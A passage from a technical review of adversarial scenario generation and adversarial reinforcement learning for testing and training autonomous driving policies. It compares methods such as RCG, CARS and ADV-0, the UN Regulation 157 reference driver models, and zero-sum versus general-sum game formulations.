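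The feasible region nevertheless made a large difference. Removing it raised the rate of collisions with a replayed car by 6.6 percentage points, to 82.7%. It also lowered the solution rate, the share of scenes the planner solved, by 34 points, to 52.7%.

The number of permitted movements also has a strong effect.

| Movements kept | Collision rate | Solution rate | Speed divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
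| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

With 10 movements the attacker is mostly harmless, and with 50 its speeds no longer match recorded driving well. An engineer could change this number at test time without retraining, much as a SAGE user changes λ. But most of the change in collision rate happens between 10 and 20 movements, so the control is coarse, and the best number could be quite different for another traffic model.

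### Comparing generated attacks with real crashes

*SAGE* and *SaFeR* judge realism by ordinary driving, but drivers who are about to crash may behave differently. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, looked for evidence of this in surveillance videos of real crashes. They selected 144 scenarios with avoidable crashes from about 1,000 videos, used image-recognition software to estimate the paths of 385 road users, and labelled by hand what each one did.

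Of the 117 manoeuvres labelled unsafe, 83 were failures to act, such as not reacting to a danger, 20 were swerves and 14 were braking. An attacker that keeps choosing the movement that brings it closest to the tested car is therefore a poor model of many real crashes, even if each of its movements is plausible.

RCG uses these crashes to choose an attacker's path. A network first learns from everyday recordings to place similar behaviour close together and to separate safe, neutral and unsafe behaviour. It then refines this arrangement using the crash data. To create a scenario, RCG takes 32 paths from DenseTNT, keeps the six that come closest to the tested car and selects the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour. Its attacks included more near misses and glancing blows, and fewer side-on collisions, than those of the method it was built on.

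Stoler and colleagues don't penalise an attacker for leaving the road when they assess realism, because vehicles often leave the road in real crashes. SAGE's map condition forbids leaving the road, which prevents absurd shortcuts across the pavement but also excludes a driver who drifts over the edge and swerves back. A designer who wants to include such cases would have to relax the condition near the road edge.

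### Harder scenarios need not train better drivers

Stoler and colleagues added RCG's selection to CAT and to SEAL, whose attacker treats the selected path as a goal and reacts on the way. They then trained driving policies on the resulting scenarios. The table shows how often various tested cars succeeded in each kind of scenario, and how policies trained on that kind performed on average across seven kinds of test.

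| Scenarios | Success in these scenarios | Success after training | Crashes after training | Off the road after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 32.1% | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with RCG | 39.2% | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 33.2% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with RCG | 39.1% | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

RCG made the scenarios easier, yet policies trained on them did better. The reported average gain of 9.2% is relative and amounts to about three percentage points. It came from the policies leaving the road less often, while their crash rates hardly changed. In one illustrated scene, the policy trained with plain SEAL overreacts to a merging car and hits another vehicle, whereas the one trained with RCG avoids both.

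The gain is modest compared with the variation between the four training runs, which was often several points. The policies also drove poorly, succeeding in only about half of the ordinary, unmodified scenes. Making scenarios easier does not by itself improve training. GOOSE, a third method, produced easier scenarios than any in the table, but policies trained on them succeeded least often, at 31.2%.

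Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simple rule-based attacker. It hit the replayed car every time, but a policy trained against it completed only 63% of the route in ordinary traffic, compared with 77% for a policy trained with SAGE. The policy trained against the rule-based attacker collided slightly less often, in 13% of scenes compared with 16%, and drove about a third more slowly. SAGE's training also gradually made the attacks stronger and more frequent, so that schedule may explain part of the difference.

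### Danger without an attacking driver

Every method in this section so far makes one vehicle drive dangerously. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the scene begins and leaves all the drivers as they are. Its generator, AdvScene, adds a vehicle with a starting position, a speed and a destination. An ordinary driving policy then controls this vehicle and reacts to the traffic.

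Many recorded scenes are poorly suited to such a method. In the Waymo data, the tested car never moves in 20% of recordings, and in 30% no other road user starts within ten metres of it. AdvScene therefore requires scenes in which the tested car has more than 25 metres to travel, and learns where to add the vehicle. The reward is 1 for a crash in which the front of the moving tested car hits something, between 0.40 and 0.85 if the tested car comes close to causing such a crash, and 0 for other crashes. A near miss by the tested car thus earns more than a crash caused by someone else. The rule is a crude test of fault, because the tested car can also run into a car that cuts in sharply.

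Across twelve combinations of driving policies, the tested car was judged at fault for a crash in 0.15% of recorded scenes and 0.97% of generated ones. The longer journey alone gave a rate of 0.38%, which explains part of the rise. These rates are small next to SAGE's or CAT's, but no driver in these scenes was trained to cause a crash. The generator still has to be tuned for each tested policy, because the weaknesses it finds in one policy do not carry over to others.

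## CARS: crashes that a careful and competent driver would have avoided

Xiao and colleagues build their test of avoidability, which is stricter than *SaFeR*'s, into a method called CARS (Context-Aware, Responsibility-attributed Scenario generation). CARS replaces the tested policy with a computed reference driver and repeats the encounter with the attacker making exactly the same movements. A crash is *attributable* to the tested policy when

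C(tested policy) = 1 and C(reference driver) = 0

where C is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

CARS can attribute a crash to the tested policy even when that policy is not at fault. If an attacker cuts in recklessly but a careful driver would still have stopped in time, CARS attributes the crash to the tested policy, whereas the attacker would be responsible under the RSS rules.

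### The standard in UN Regulation 157

The reference driver comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), limited them to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h. An active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Where the regulation sets no more specific test, the system must limit risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

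To apply this standard, an authority has to decide which crashes such a driver could prevent. Annex 3 of the regulation gives guidance. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes the three situations the annex covers: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one. The annex contains two driver models, both of which can only brake. One comes from Japan's car manufacturers' association, and the other is the *Fuzzy Safety Model*. Xiao and colleagues use the Fuzzy Safety Model as their main reference driver, then repeat the check with the Japanese model and with a driver that brakes according to RSS.

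The UN extended the standard beyond lane keeping on 24 June 2026, when its vehicle regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must match or exceed a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate its safety through simulation, track tests and road trials. Their simulation tools must also meet credibility criteria. The regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the new rules as Regulation 185.

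UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month, but a UN official told the news agency AFP that they would take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Regulation 157 remains relevant, but its two driver models cover only three motorway situations, while cars approved under the new rules may also drive in cities.

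### When and how hard the reference driver brakes

The Fuzzy Safety Model first checks whether another car is about to enter its path. In the version that Xiao and colleagues print, it considers braking only if all four of these conditions hold:

- the other car is completely ahead of it;
- the other car is moving sideways towards it;
- it is driving faster than the other car;
- the other car will reach its path before it has driven past.

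Read literally, these conditions would stop the model from braking for a car that slows down directly ahead, because that car has no sideways speed. Regulation 157 covers this situation, so the program presumably handles it separately.

If the check finds a risk, the model calculates two distances:

safe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7)

Here v is the reference driver's speed, u is the other car's speed and 0.75 seconds is the reaction time. The reference driver's comfortable braking rate is 4 m/s² and its maximum is 6 m/s². The model assumes that the other car could brake at 7 m/s². It subtracts 2 m from the actual gap and compares the result with the safe and unsafe distances. The reference driver's braking rises steadily from zero at the safe distance to 4 m/s² at the unsafe distance.

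A second pair of distances tells the model when a collision is imminent. If the reference driver is travelling at a constant speed, they are

0.75(v − u) + (v − u)²/(2 × 4) and 0.75(v − u) + (v − u)²/(2 × 6)

Between these two distances, braking rises from 4 to 6 m/s². The table shows the result for a reference driver travelling at 20 m/s when a car cuts in at 15 m/s.

| Gap | Braking the model chooses |
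|---|---|
| 60 m | none |
| 40 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 20 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 6 m | 5.7 m/s² |
| 5 m | 6.0 m/s² |

After the reaction time, the braking force builds up over a few tenths of a second.

The driver in the Japanese model reacts later and brakes harder. This driver ignores another car until that car has moved 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, and does so at 7.6 m/s².

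Because these delays are fixed, the model handles fast cut-ins worst. If the other car moves sideways at s m/s, it has moved at least 0.375 + 1.15s metres by the time the model brakes. At 0.5 m/s that is 0.95 m, which puts a 1.8 m wide car just over the line of a 3.5 m lane. At 1.5 m/s it is 2.1 m, which puts the car well inside the reference driver's lane.

### Choosing the attacker and proposing its movements

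To choose which car should attack, CARS uses a classifier that scores the surrounding cars at each step on 13 measurements, such as distance, relative speed and direction of approach. A new car takes over as attacker only if it has the highest score for five steps, or half a second, so a brief lead does not interrupt an attack. The attacker changed at least once in 12–16% of runs.

In 135 labelled pairs of a tested car and an attacker, the classifier ranked the labelled attacker first 83.0% of the time and among the top three 97.8%. However, Xiao and colleagues report no experiment in which one car stays the attacker throughout, so it isn't clear how much switching attackers contributes.

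A *diffusion model*, first trained on recorded driving, generates candidate movements for the attacker. It starts with random numbers and refines them in steps into two seconds of accelerations and turn rates, using the map and the recent motion of the cars. At each step, it represents the possible movements with a mixture of eight bell curves instead of one, so that when a driver could sensibly go either left or right around an obstacle, each option can have its own curve. A single curve would have to be centred between the two options, which points straight at the obstacle.

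PPO, which also trained the STARS attackers, then adjusts the diffusion model to produce movements that earn a higher reward. The tested policy and the background traffic stay fixed.

### The reward has no reference driver in it

Xiao and colleagues describe the attacker as optimised for crashes attributable to the tested policy. The reward in their methods section is

R = w₁ · progress + w₂ · sideways proximity + w₃ · sideways closing + collision bonus − time penalty

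where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights whose values they don't list. The first three terms guide the attacker towards the tested car:

- Progress is the share of the lengthwise distance that the attacker closes within a short window.
- Sideways proximity is higher when the attacker is closer to the tested car's path, and becomes negative if the attacker is not getting closer.
- Sideways closing is the share of the sideways distance that it closes per second.

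If an attacker reduces the lengthwise distance from 20 m to 15 m and the sideways distance from 3 m to 2 m in one second, it scores 0.25 for progress and about 0.33 for sideways closing. The formula limits both terms to between −0.5 and 1, so the penalty for retreating is small.

The reward is attack-only in that none of its terms depends on what a reference driver would have done or penalises the attacker for damaging its own car. Attribution happens after the attack, when the program replays each crash with the reference driver. It discards no crashes at this stage, so the published attribution rates are shares of all the crashes the attacker caused.

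The high rates must therefore come mainly from other parts of the design. The most likely source is the diffusion model, which keeps the attacker close to normal driving. Averaged across runs, the attacker's hardest acceleration or braking was only 2.26 m/s². The terms for a gradual approach may also give a careful driver time to react, although Xiao and colleagues ran no experiment without them. When they replaced the attacker's eight bell curves with one, attribution fell from 88.7% to 45.2%.

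CARS could easily give the collision bonus only when the reference driver avoids the crash, but the attacker could then exploit the reference driver's habits. The teacher in asymmetric self-play has a similar reward, because it loses reward if it can't drive its own scenario safely. To exploit the reference driver, a CARS attacker could drift slightly towards the tested car, wait until the Fuzzy Safety Model would have slowed down, and then cut in very fast. A human driver might reasonably ignore the first drift and be unable to avoid the cut-in. The current attacker has no incentive to do this, because its reward doesn't depend on whether the reference driver would have avoided the crash.

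### Replaying the crash with another driver

In the replay, the reference driver follows the path that the tested car took and changes only its speed. At time t, its speed is

v(t) = v_original(t) − Δv(t)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_original is the tested car's speed in the original run and Δv is the total speed the reference driver has shed by braking.

This formula adds the reference driver's braking to any braking the tested car had already done. If the tested car was braking at 5 m/s² and the model adds 6, the replayed car slows at 11 m/s², which is more than 1 g and nearly twice the model's limit. Some crashes may therefore count as avoidable only because the formula combines two drivers' braking. If the tested car was instead accelerating at 2 m/s², the replayed car slows at only 4 m/s², and an avoidable crash may count as unavoidable. Xiao and colleagues don't report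 how often the tested cars were braking or accelerating, so we can't tell which error is more common.

Keeping the original path creates a different problem, for example when the tested car changes lanes into an attacker driving beside it. The reference driver makes the same lane change, and the Fuzzy Safety Model doesn't brake because the attacker isn't ahead. The crash happens again and counts as unavoidable, although a careful driver would have stayed in lane. Many of the highway crashes in the STARS tests happened while the tested car was changing lanes, and this replay could miss such failures.

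Xiao and colleagues argue that their attribution rate is a lower bound on the share of avoidable crashes. If a driver who can only brake avoids a crash, at least one acceptable way of driving avoids it, and allowing steering as well could only increase the number of crashes avoided. This holds as long as the replayed car stays within the physical limits of a real car, which the added braking may exceed. The bound also concerns what was physically possible, so a careful person might still have failed to avoid some of those crashes.

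### How much the verdict depends on the reference driver

The main test used nuScenes, a dataset of city driving recorded in Boston and Singapore. CARS produced 408 crashes in this test. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Reference driver | Crashes it would have avoided | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 362 | 88.7% |
| Japanese model | 325 | 79.7% |
| RSS | 396 | 97.1% |
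| All three | 301 | 73.8% |
| None of them | 9 | 2.2% |

For the remaining 98 crashes, about one in four, whether the crash counts as avoidable depends on which reference driver is used. A developer would do well to start with the 301 that all three reference drivers would have avoided. The RSS figure is the hardest to interpret because Xiao and colleagues don't list the RSS parameters, which affect whether a crash counts as avoidable.

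Olleja and colleagues compared the two models in Regulation 157 with real drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a US study. In each, a slower car abruptly changed lanes in front of a driver, who avoided a collision by braking. The researchers removed that braking and let each model drive instead. If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

The Japanese model braked in 34 events. In 27 of these it braked later than the human driver had, and it crashed in three. Its median delay was half a second. The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash, but it braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away. Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, had already tested both models on everyday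 German motorway traffic, where the Fuzzy Safety Model often reacted to cars in the next lane that never crossed the lane line.

Olleja and colleagues think the drivers in their sample were probably no more careful than average, so a careful and competent driver should have done at least as well. By that standard, the Japanese model is too weak and fails to avoid some crashes that a careful driver would have prevented. Its 79.7% may therefore be too low as an estimate of what careful people would avoid. The Fuzzy Safety Model's 88.7% may be too high, because the model may slow down for small movements that a competent driver would ignore. This evidence comes from only 38 cut-ins, and the researchers had excluded drivers who steered away.

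### Comparison with STRIVE, SafeSim and a rule-based attacker

Xiao and colleagues applied the same attribution check to three other generators. STRIVE searches for crashes using a learned traffic model, SafeSim steers its attackers with a diffusion model, and Bezier-CAT is a rule-based attacker that plots a course to intercept the tested car. The crash totals in the table are estimates calculated from the reported percentages and the number of attributable crashes.

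| Generator | Crashes | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS | Infeasible time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | about 410 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |
| SafeSim | 29 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | about 570 | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| CARS with one bell curve | 62 | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% | 27.40% |
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

A time step is infeasible if the attacker accelerates, brakes, corners or changes its acceleration beyond set limits, such as 7 m/s² for braking. CARS produced 352 attributable crashes in which the attacker never exceeded a limit, STRIVE produced three, and SafeSim and Bezier-CAT produced none.

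CARS leads by a wide margin under every reference driver, but two of the three methods it is compared with are weak baselines. SafeSim's rate comes from only 29 crashes, 13 of them attributable, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between roughly 28% and 62%. Bezier-CAT's attackers drove in ways no car can, with an average peak acceleration of 28.9 m/s², about three times gravity, and an average peak turn rate of more than one and a half full turns per second. The original CAT chooses among paths proposed by a network trained on real traffic, so we can infer little about it from these figures.

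Xiao and colleagues also chose the measure used to compare the methods, and the developers of the other generators had no chance to tune them for it. Since CARS applies its attribution check only after the attack, an engineer could add the same check to any generator and discard the crashes that fail it. The important comparison is then how many attributable, physically possible crashes each method finds in the same amount of simulation. CARS found more of these crashes in total, but Xiao and colleagues don't report how many runs each method needed.

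The results were stable over seven repetitions of the nuScenes test, but all seven used the same trained attacker, so they don't show how much the rate would change if the attacker were retrained.

### A better driver can lower the attribution rate

The attribution rate also depends on how well the tested policy drives. Suppose a careful driver could avoid a crash in 95% of the encounters an attacker creates, and the tested policy always crashes in the other 5%. The table shows how the rate changes as the tested policy improves while the attacker stays the same.

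| Tested policy crashes in this share of avoidable encounters | Attribution rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 1% | 16% |

As the tested policy improves, it avoids more of the avoidable crashes, so unavoidable ones make up a larger share of those that remain. A high attribution rate can therefore mean that the attacks were fair, that the tested policy was poor, or both. About 36% of the attributable nuScenes crashes were in the easiest category, where the reference driver needs only comfortable braking. Good driving software should seldom crash in such situations.

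The tested policies were all research models. The main one was a diffusion planner with the same kind of mixture as the attacker. The other two were a diffusion planner with a single bell curve and CTG, other researchers' diffusion model for simulating traffic. Attribution hardly changed when the trained attacker faced these two: it was 87.8% with the single-curve planner and 86.0% with CTG.

The number of crashes did change, to about 180 for the second planner and 315 for CTG. If all three planners faced the same number of attacks, the second crashed less than half as often as the one the attacker had trained against. It also had about half as many unattributed crashes (22 instead of 46), which suggests that it got into fewer hopeless situations. The simple calculation above leaves out this effect. Xiao and colleagues report no crash rates for these planners in ordinary traffic, so we don't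 know how well any of them drives without an attacker.

### Chinese highways and German roundabouts

Xiao and colleagues then used the attacker, without retraining it, in traffic recorded by drones on highways in four Chinese cities and at a roundabout in Germany.

| Location | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets (nuScenes) | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
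| German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

Of the three settings, the highways are closest to the roads that Regulation 157 covers, but attribution is 12 points lower there than on city streets. The city and roundabout figures come from using the regulation's models outside the situations they are meant for.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the low rate at the roundabout to the many conflicts that come from the side, where a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a crash. The model's first check probably also contributes, since it prevents braking for a car that is alongside. The 2021 version of Regulation 157 did not let a car steer across a lane marking to avoid a collision, but the 2023 version includes this as an emergency manoeuvre.

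The rate could also be low because the attacker caused more crashes that nobody could have avoided, since it was trained on city streets and was now driving on a curve. The Fuzzy Safety Model failed to avoid about 394 of the roundabout crashes. Replaying them with a reference driver that can steer and that gives way before entering would show how many a careful driver could not have avoided.

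## Training the driving policy against the attacker: zero-sum and general-sum games

Most of the attackers described so far faced a fixed driving policy. To repair the faults these attackers find, a developer can train the driving policy as well, which turns the test into a game between two learners. Researchers still disagree about whether that game should be zero-sum, partly because of the limits of the theoretical guarantees.

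### What a zero-sum game guarantees

Suppose the tested car is about to pass another car on a highway. It can drive fast or cautiously, and the attacker can stay in its lane or cut in. The table gives the tested policy's reward in this invented example.

| | Attacker stays in lane | Attacker cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| Tested car drives fast | 10 | −10 (crash) |
| Tested car drives cautiously | 4 | 2 |

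If the attacker receives the negative of these numbers, it does better by cutting in, whatever the tested car does. The tested car's best reply is to drive cautiously, which gives it 2. This pair of behaviours is an equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing only its own.

Every zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of actions has at least one equilibrium, as long as the players may choose among their actions at random. All its equilibria give the tested policy the same reward, called the *value* of the game, which is 2 here. An equilibrium driving policy earns at least this value on average against any attacker the game allows.

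The proof is short. Let U(π, ψ) be the tested policy's expected reward when it follows policy π and the attacker follows ψ. If (π₁, ψ₁) and (π₂, ψ₂) are both equilibria, then

U(π₁, ψ₁) ≥ U(π₂, ψ₁) ≥ U(π₂, ψ₂)

The left-hand inequality holds because the tested policy cannot gain by leaving π₁, and the right-hand one because the attacker cannot do more harm by leaving ψ₂. Swapping the two equilibria gives the same inequalities in reverse, so all these rewards are equal. The strategies are therefore *interchangeable*, meaning that π₁ and ψ₂ also form an equilibrium. A developer who trains twice and reaches two different equilibria can use either driving policy, regardless of which attacker it trained with.

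The guarantee has a price. In traffic where nobody cuts in, the cautious policy earns 4 and a fast one would earn 10.

### A cost that depends only on the attacker

Now suppose cutting in reduces the attacker's reward by 5, whether or not the cars crash. Against a fast car, the attacker still does better by cutting in, which gives it 10 − 5 = 5 instead of −10. Against a cautious car, it does better by staying in its lane, which gives it −4 instead of −7. At equilibrium, both choose at random, with the tested car driving fast one time in six and the attacker cutting in one time in three. The tested policy's average reward is then about 3.3.

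The two rewards no longer add up to zero, but the game keeps most of its zero-sum structure. Write the attacker's reward as −U(π, ψ) − c(ψ), where c is its cost, and define

V(π, ψ) = U(π, ψ) + c(ψ)

The attacker receives −V. The tested policy receives U, but it cannot change c, so any change in its driving that raises U raises V by the same amount. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game played for V, and the equilibrium strategies remain interchangeable.

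However, the guarantee is weaker. The tested policy is now guaranteed to earn only at least the value of V, which is 5 here, minus whatever penalty the attacker accepts. Against an attacker that ignores the penalty and always cuts in, the new driving policy earns 0 on average, while the purely cautious one earns 2.

This argument needs two conditions:

- Apart from the cost, the attacker's reward must be the exact negative of the tested policy's reward, or a fixed positive multiple of that negative.
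- The expected cost must be the same however the tested car drives.

Closed-loop simulation usually violates the condition that the tested car must not affect the attacker's penalty. If the penalty applies at every step, its total depends on the situations the attacker meets and on how long the episode lasts, and the tested car influences both. The condition holds if the attacker commits to a path before the run begins, or if designers calculate the penalty on a fixed set of situations.

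A hard limit on the attacker's actions, such as a cap on its braking, avoids this difficulty because it removes options without changing any rewards. The game stays zero-sum, and the guarantee covers every attacker that stays within the limit.

### A penalty for crashing depends on both drivers

Suppose instead that the attacker receives a penalty C only when the cars crash. If C is below 20, cutting in is still its best action in every case. If C is 25, cutting in on a fast car gives the attacker a reward of 10 − 25 = −15, which is worse than the −10 for staying in lane. The attacker therefore stays in lane when the other car is fast, but still cuts in on a cautious car.

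The game now has two equilibria without randomization and one with it. In one of the first two, the tested car drives fast, the attacker stays in its lane, and the tested policy earns 10. In the other, the tested car drives cautiously, the attacker cuts in, and the tested policy earns 2. The game therefore has no single value, and strategies from different equilibria are not interchangeable, because the fast driver and the attacker that cuts in would crash.

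The earlier rewriting fails here because making this a zero-sum game would require adding C to the tested policy's reward whenever the cars crash, which would reward it for crashing. The exception is when the tested policy's reward consists only of a crash penalty and every crash involves both cars. If each crash gives the tested policy −1 and the attacker 1 − C, the game is a scaled version of a zero-sum game when C is below 1. When C is above 1, both policies get more reward by avoiding crashes.

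A penalty for crashing can therefore suit a test of frozen software but teach a learning policy undesirable behavior. In the fast equilibrium, the tested car relies on the other driver wanting to avoid damage. Most human drivers would give way, but a distracted one would not, and the policy has no guarantee of safety against that driver. This is a prediction from a small example, not a measured result.

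### Why training may miss the equilibrium

Training may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists. In the game where cutting in carries a penalty of 5, training cycles if each side in turn learns its best reply to the other. When the car drives fast, the attacker learns to cut in. The car then learns to drive cautiously, the attacker responds by staying in lane, and the car goes back to driving fast.

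*Robust adversarial reinforcement learning* (RARL; Pinto et al., 2017) alternates in this way, but each side makes only a few updates per turn. In *fictitious self-play*, each side learns its best reply to the average of the other's past behaviour. In the example, the car stays cautious as long as the attacker has cut in more than a third of the time, so behaviour changes less abruptly. In finite two-player zero-sum games, the players' average behaviour converges to an equilibrium. *Neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP) gives each player one network that learns its best reply and another that imitates the player's past behaviour. The networks only approximate the best reply and the average behaviour, so the convergence proof does not fully carry over.

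### The direct comparison by Ma and colleagues

Ma and colleagues tried both kinds of game with both training methods. A simulated car had to keep its lane or move to a neighbouring one on a straight three-lane road without other traffic. The adversary was a disturbance to the car's controls rather than another road user. It altered the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values (0.6 m/s² and 4°).

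The driver earned at most 3.5 per step, mainly for staying near the middle of its target lane. Leaving the road cost it 5 and ended the run, which otherwise lasted up to 200 steps of 0.05 seconds. The zero-sum adversary received the negative of this reward. In the other version it also received a cooperative bonus at each step:

- 3 if its change to the acceleration was below the cap, and otherwise 0;
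- 3 if its change to the steering was below the cap, and otherwise 0.

Ma and colleagues intended the bonus to adjust the difficulty automatically. Early in training, the driver does badly under any disturbance, so the adversary may as well choose a mild one and get the bonus. Once the driver copes with mild disturbances, stronger ones become worth the lost bonus. The formula gives the same bonus for a disturbance of 19% as for one of 1%. But the adversary draws its disturbances from a bell curve, so if it aims close to the cap, it presumably overshoots often.

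They describe three failures in zero-sum training. Some drivers became so cautious that they performed poorly, like the cautious car in the example. Some failed early in training and never recovered. Others overfitted to an adversary that always applied the largest disturbance.

Ma and colleagues trained five policies: an ordinary one with no adversary, and one for each combination of game and training method. They then ran each policy 500 times in each of several tests. The policy trained with both NFSP and the bonus did best:

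- Under random disturbances with many extreme values, it never left the road. The ordinary policy was nearly as safe, but its reward fell faster as the disturbances became more extreme.
- Against a new adversary trained specifically to defeat it, it again never left the road and earned about 400 per run, or 2 per step. The ordinary policy's performance collapsed as its adversary improved.
- When the researchers limited how fast the steering could change, or altered the distance between the axles, it left the road less often than the ordinary policy and earned slightly less.

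Neither change was enough by itself. The other three adversarially trained policies often did worse than the ordinary one in both safety and reward. Ma and colleagues suspect that the training of these policies converged to poor equilibria.

With no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.6%. The comparison between methods is much less certain because it uses only one trained network per method. The researchers also chose the bonus of 3 because it gave the best result among several values they tried.

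Judging from the formulas, the bonus may also have helped by giving the adversary a reason to keep the car on the road, and this may have mattered more than keeping disturbances small. Even against a perfect driver, an adversary that stays below both caps earns 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 per step, or 250 over 100 steps. Forcing the car off the road earns it 5 once, plus at most one more bonus, and ends the run. Unless the discount factor is low, this adversary does best by disrupting the driving without ending the run. A zero-sum adversary loses up to 3.5 per step while the car drives well, so it does best by forcing the car off the road at once. The bonus also violates the condition on cost, since the total bonus depends on how long the driver lasts.

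### Paying the adversary only for collisions

Two methods from Beijing Jiaotong University abandon the zero-sum reward for a different reason. In IGCARL, by Fan and colleagues, and in CARRL, which Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, describe, the adversary earns 1 for a collision and nothing else. The driver's reward per step is

speed / maximum speed − 1 if there is a collision

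Both adversaries alter the driving policy's observations. They select a target acceleration for the car, then search for a small change to the observed positions and speeds that makes the policy output that acceleration.

In Fan and colleagues' left-turn scenario, as in the first section's highway example, a zero-sum adversary would gain more by stopping the car than by making it crash. The car averages about 12.6 m/s out of a possible 15, which earns it a reward of roughly 0.84 per step. If it crashes at step 15 and the episode ends, its total reward is about 15 × 0.84 − 1 = 11.6. If the adversary tricks it into stopping after five steps and standing still, its total is only about 4.2.

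Both methods also constrain the driver during training. IGCARL requires it to choose similar accelerations for true and altered observations. On true observations, it must also avoid actions that the adversary's critic rates as likely to end in a collision. CARRL's adversary may attack in at most five of an episode's 30 steps, so altered observations are rare. The program therefore takes half of each training batch from a separate store of attacked steps, much as Wachi samples failures separately.

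The table gives the share of left turns completed without a collision. The limit is the largest change the adversary may make to any observed value. SAC is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, SAC-Lag adds a safety constraint to it, and DARRL is an earlier method that trains against altered observations.

| Method | Limit | Success | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGCARL | 0.01 | 96.0% | 99.2% (SAC) |
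| IGCARL | 0.03 | 74.5% | 57.3% (DARRL) |
| IGCARL | 0.05 | 87.2% | 68.2% (DARRL) |
| CARRL | 0.03 | 96.3% | 68.0% (SAC-Lag) |
| CARRL | 0.05 | 95.6% | 48.2% (SAC-Lag) |
| CARRL | 0.07 | 61.3% | 38.7% (SAC-Lag) |

The gain of at least 27.9% that Fan and colleagues report is relative, and corresponds to 19 percentage points under the strongest attack. Under the weakest attack, three competitors did better than IGCARL. IGCARL succeeded more often when the attack limit was 0.05 than when it was 0.03. An adversary with the larger limit can do everything the weaker one can, so at least one of these adversaries was far from the worst case.

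CARRL's advantage is larger, but its car was the slowest, averaging 11.0 m/s without any attack, while the six competitors averaged between 12.6 and 13.0 m/s. Wei and colleagues consider this a justified trade-off. Some of the extra safety may come from driving slowly rather than from resisting the attack.

The competitors' results also vary between the two papers. Both papers tested DARRL on a left turn in SUMO with the same default traffic density, but without an attack it completed 98.5% of the turns in Fan and colleagues' experiments and 81.7% in Wei and colleagues'. Differences in training could therefore account for part of any lead over the competitors.

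Fan and colleagues did not train a version of their driver against a zero-sum adversary, and CARRL's main comparison does not include one either. Each method changes several things at once, so the results support each method as a whole but do not show that the collision-only reward produced the gains.

### A zero-sum game that stays close to normal traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) defends the zero-sum game with a method called ADV-0, in which the attacker is a vehicle. It argues that an attacker rewarded only for collisions misses failures such as leaving the road or stalling at a junction, so the driving policy learns to avoid a few kinds of crash but remains vulnerable to other failures.

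This seems to contradict Fan and colleagues, who regard lost efficiency as a distraction. The weights in the driver's reward explain much of the disagreement. ADV-0's driver is penalised heavily for collisions and for leaving the road, so an attacker that minimises the driver's reward has a strong incentive to cause serious failures. In IGCARL, the penalty for a crash is no larger than the reward for one step at full speed, so the same attacker would have a stronger incentive to cause delay.

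ADV-0's attacker maximises

−J − τ · KL(attacker ‖ normal traffic)

where J is the tested policy's expected total reward. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the attacker's choice of paths departs from that of a model trained on recorded driving. The number τ sets the weight of this penalty. The best attacker then chooses each path with a probability proportional to

(probability in normal traffic) × exp(−J/τ)

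where J is now the tested policy's reward against that path.

Suppose a driver stays in lane 99% of the time, which gives the tested policy a reward of 50, and cuts in 1% of the time, which gives it 20. The attacker cuts in 4% of the time with τ = 20, 17% with τ = 10, and 80% with τ = 5. A path that never occurs in the traffic model keeps a probability of zero, but a very unlikely path that rams the tested car can still end up with most of the probability if τ is small enough.

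The KL penalty meets the conditions set out earlier. The attacker picks its whole path from the starting scene, before the run begins, so the tested car cannot affect the penalty. ADV-0 is therefore a zero-sum game in structure, even though the printed rewards do not cancel. ADV-0 also restrains its attacker more than the "general-sum" IGCARL, which only caps the size of the change.

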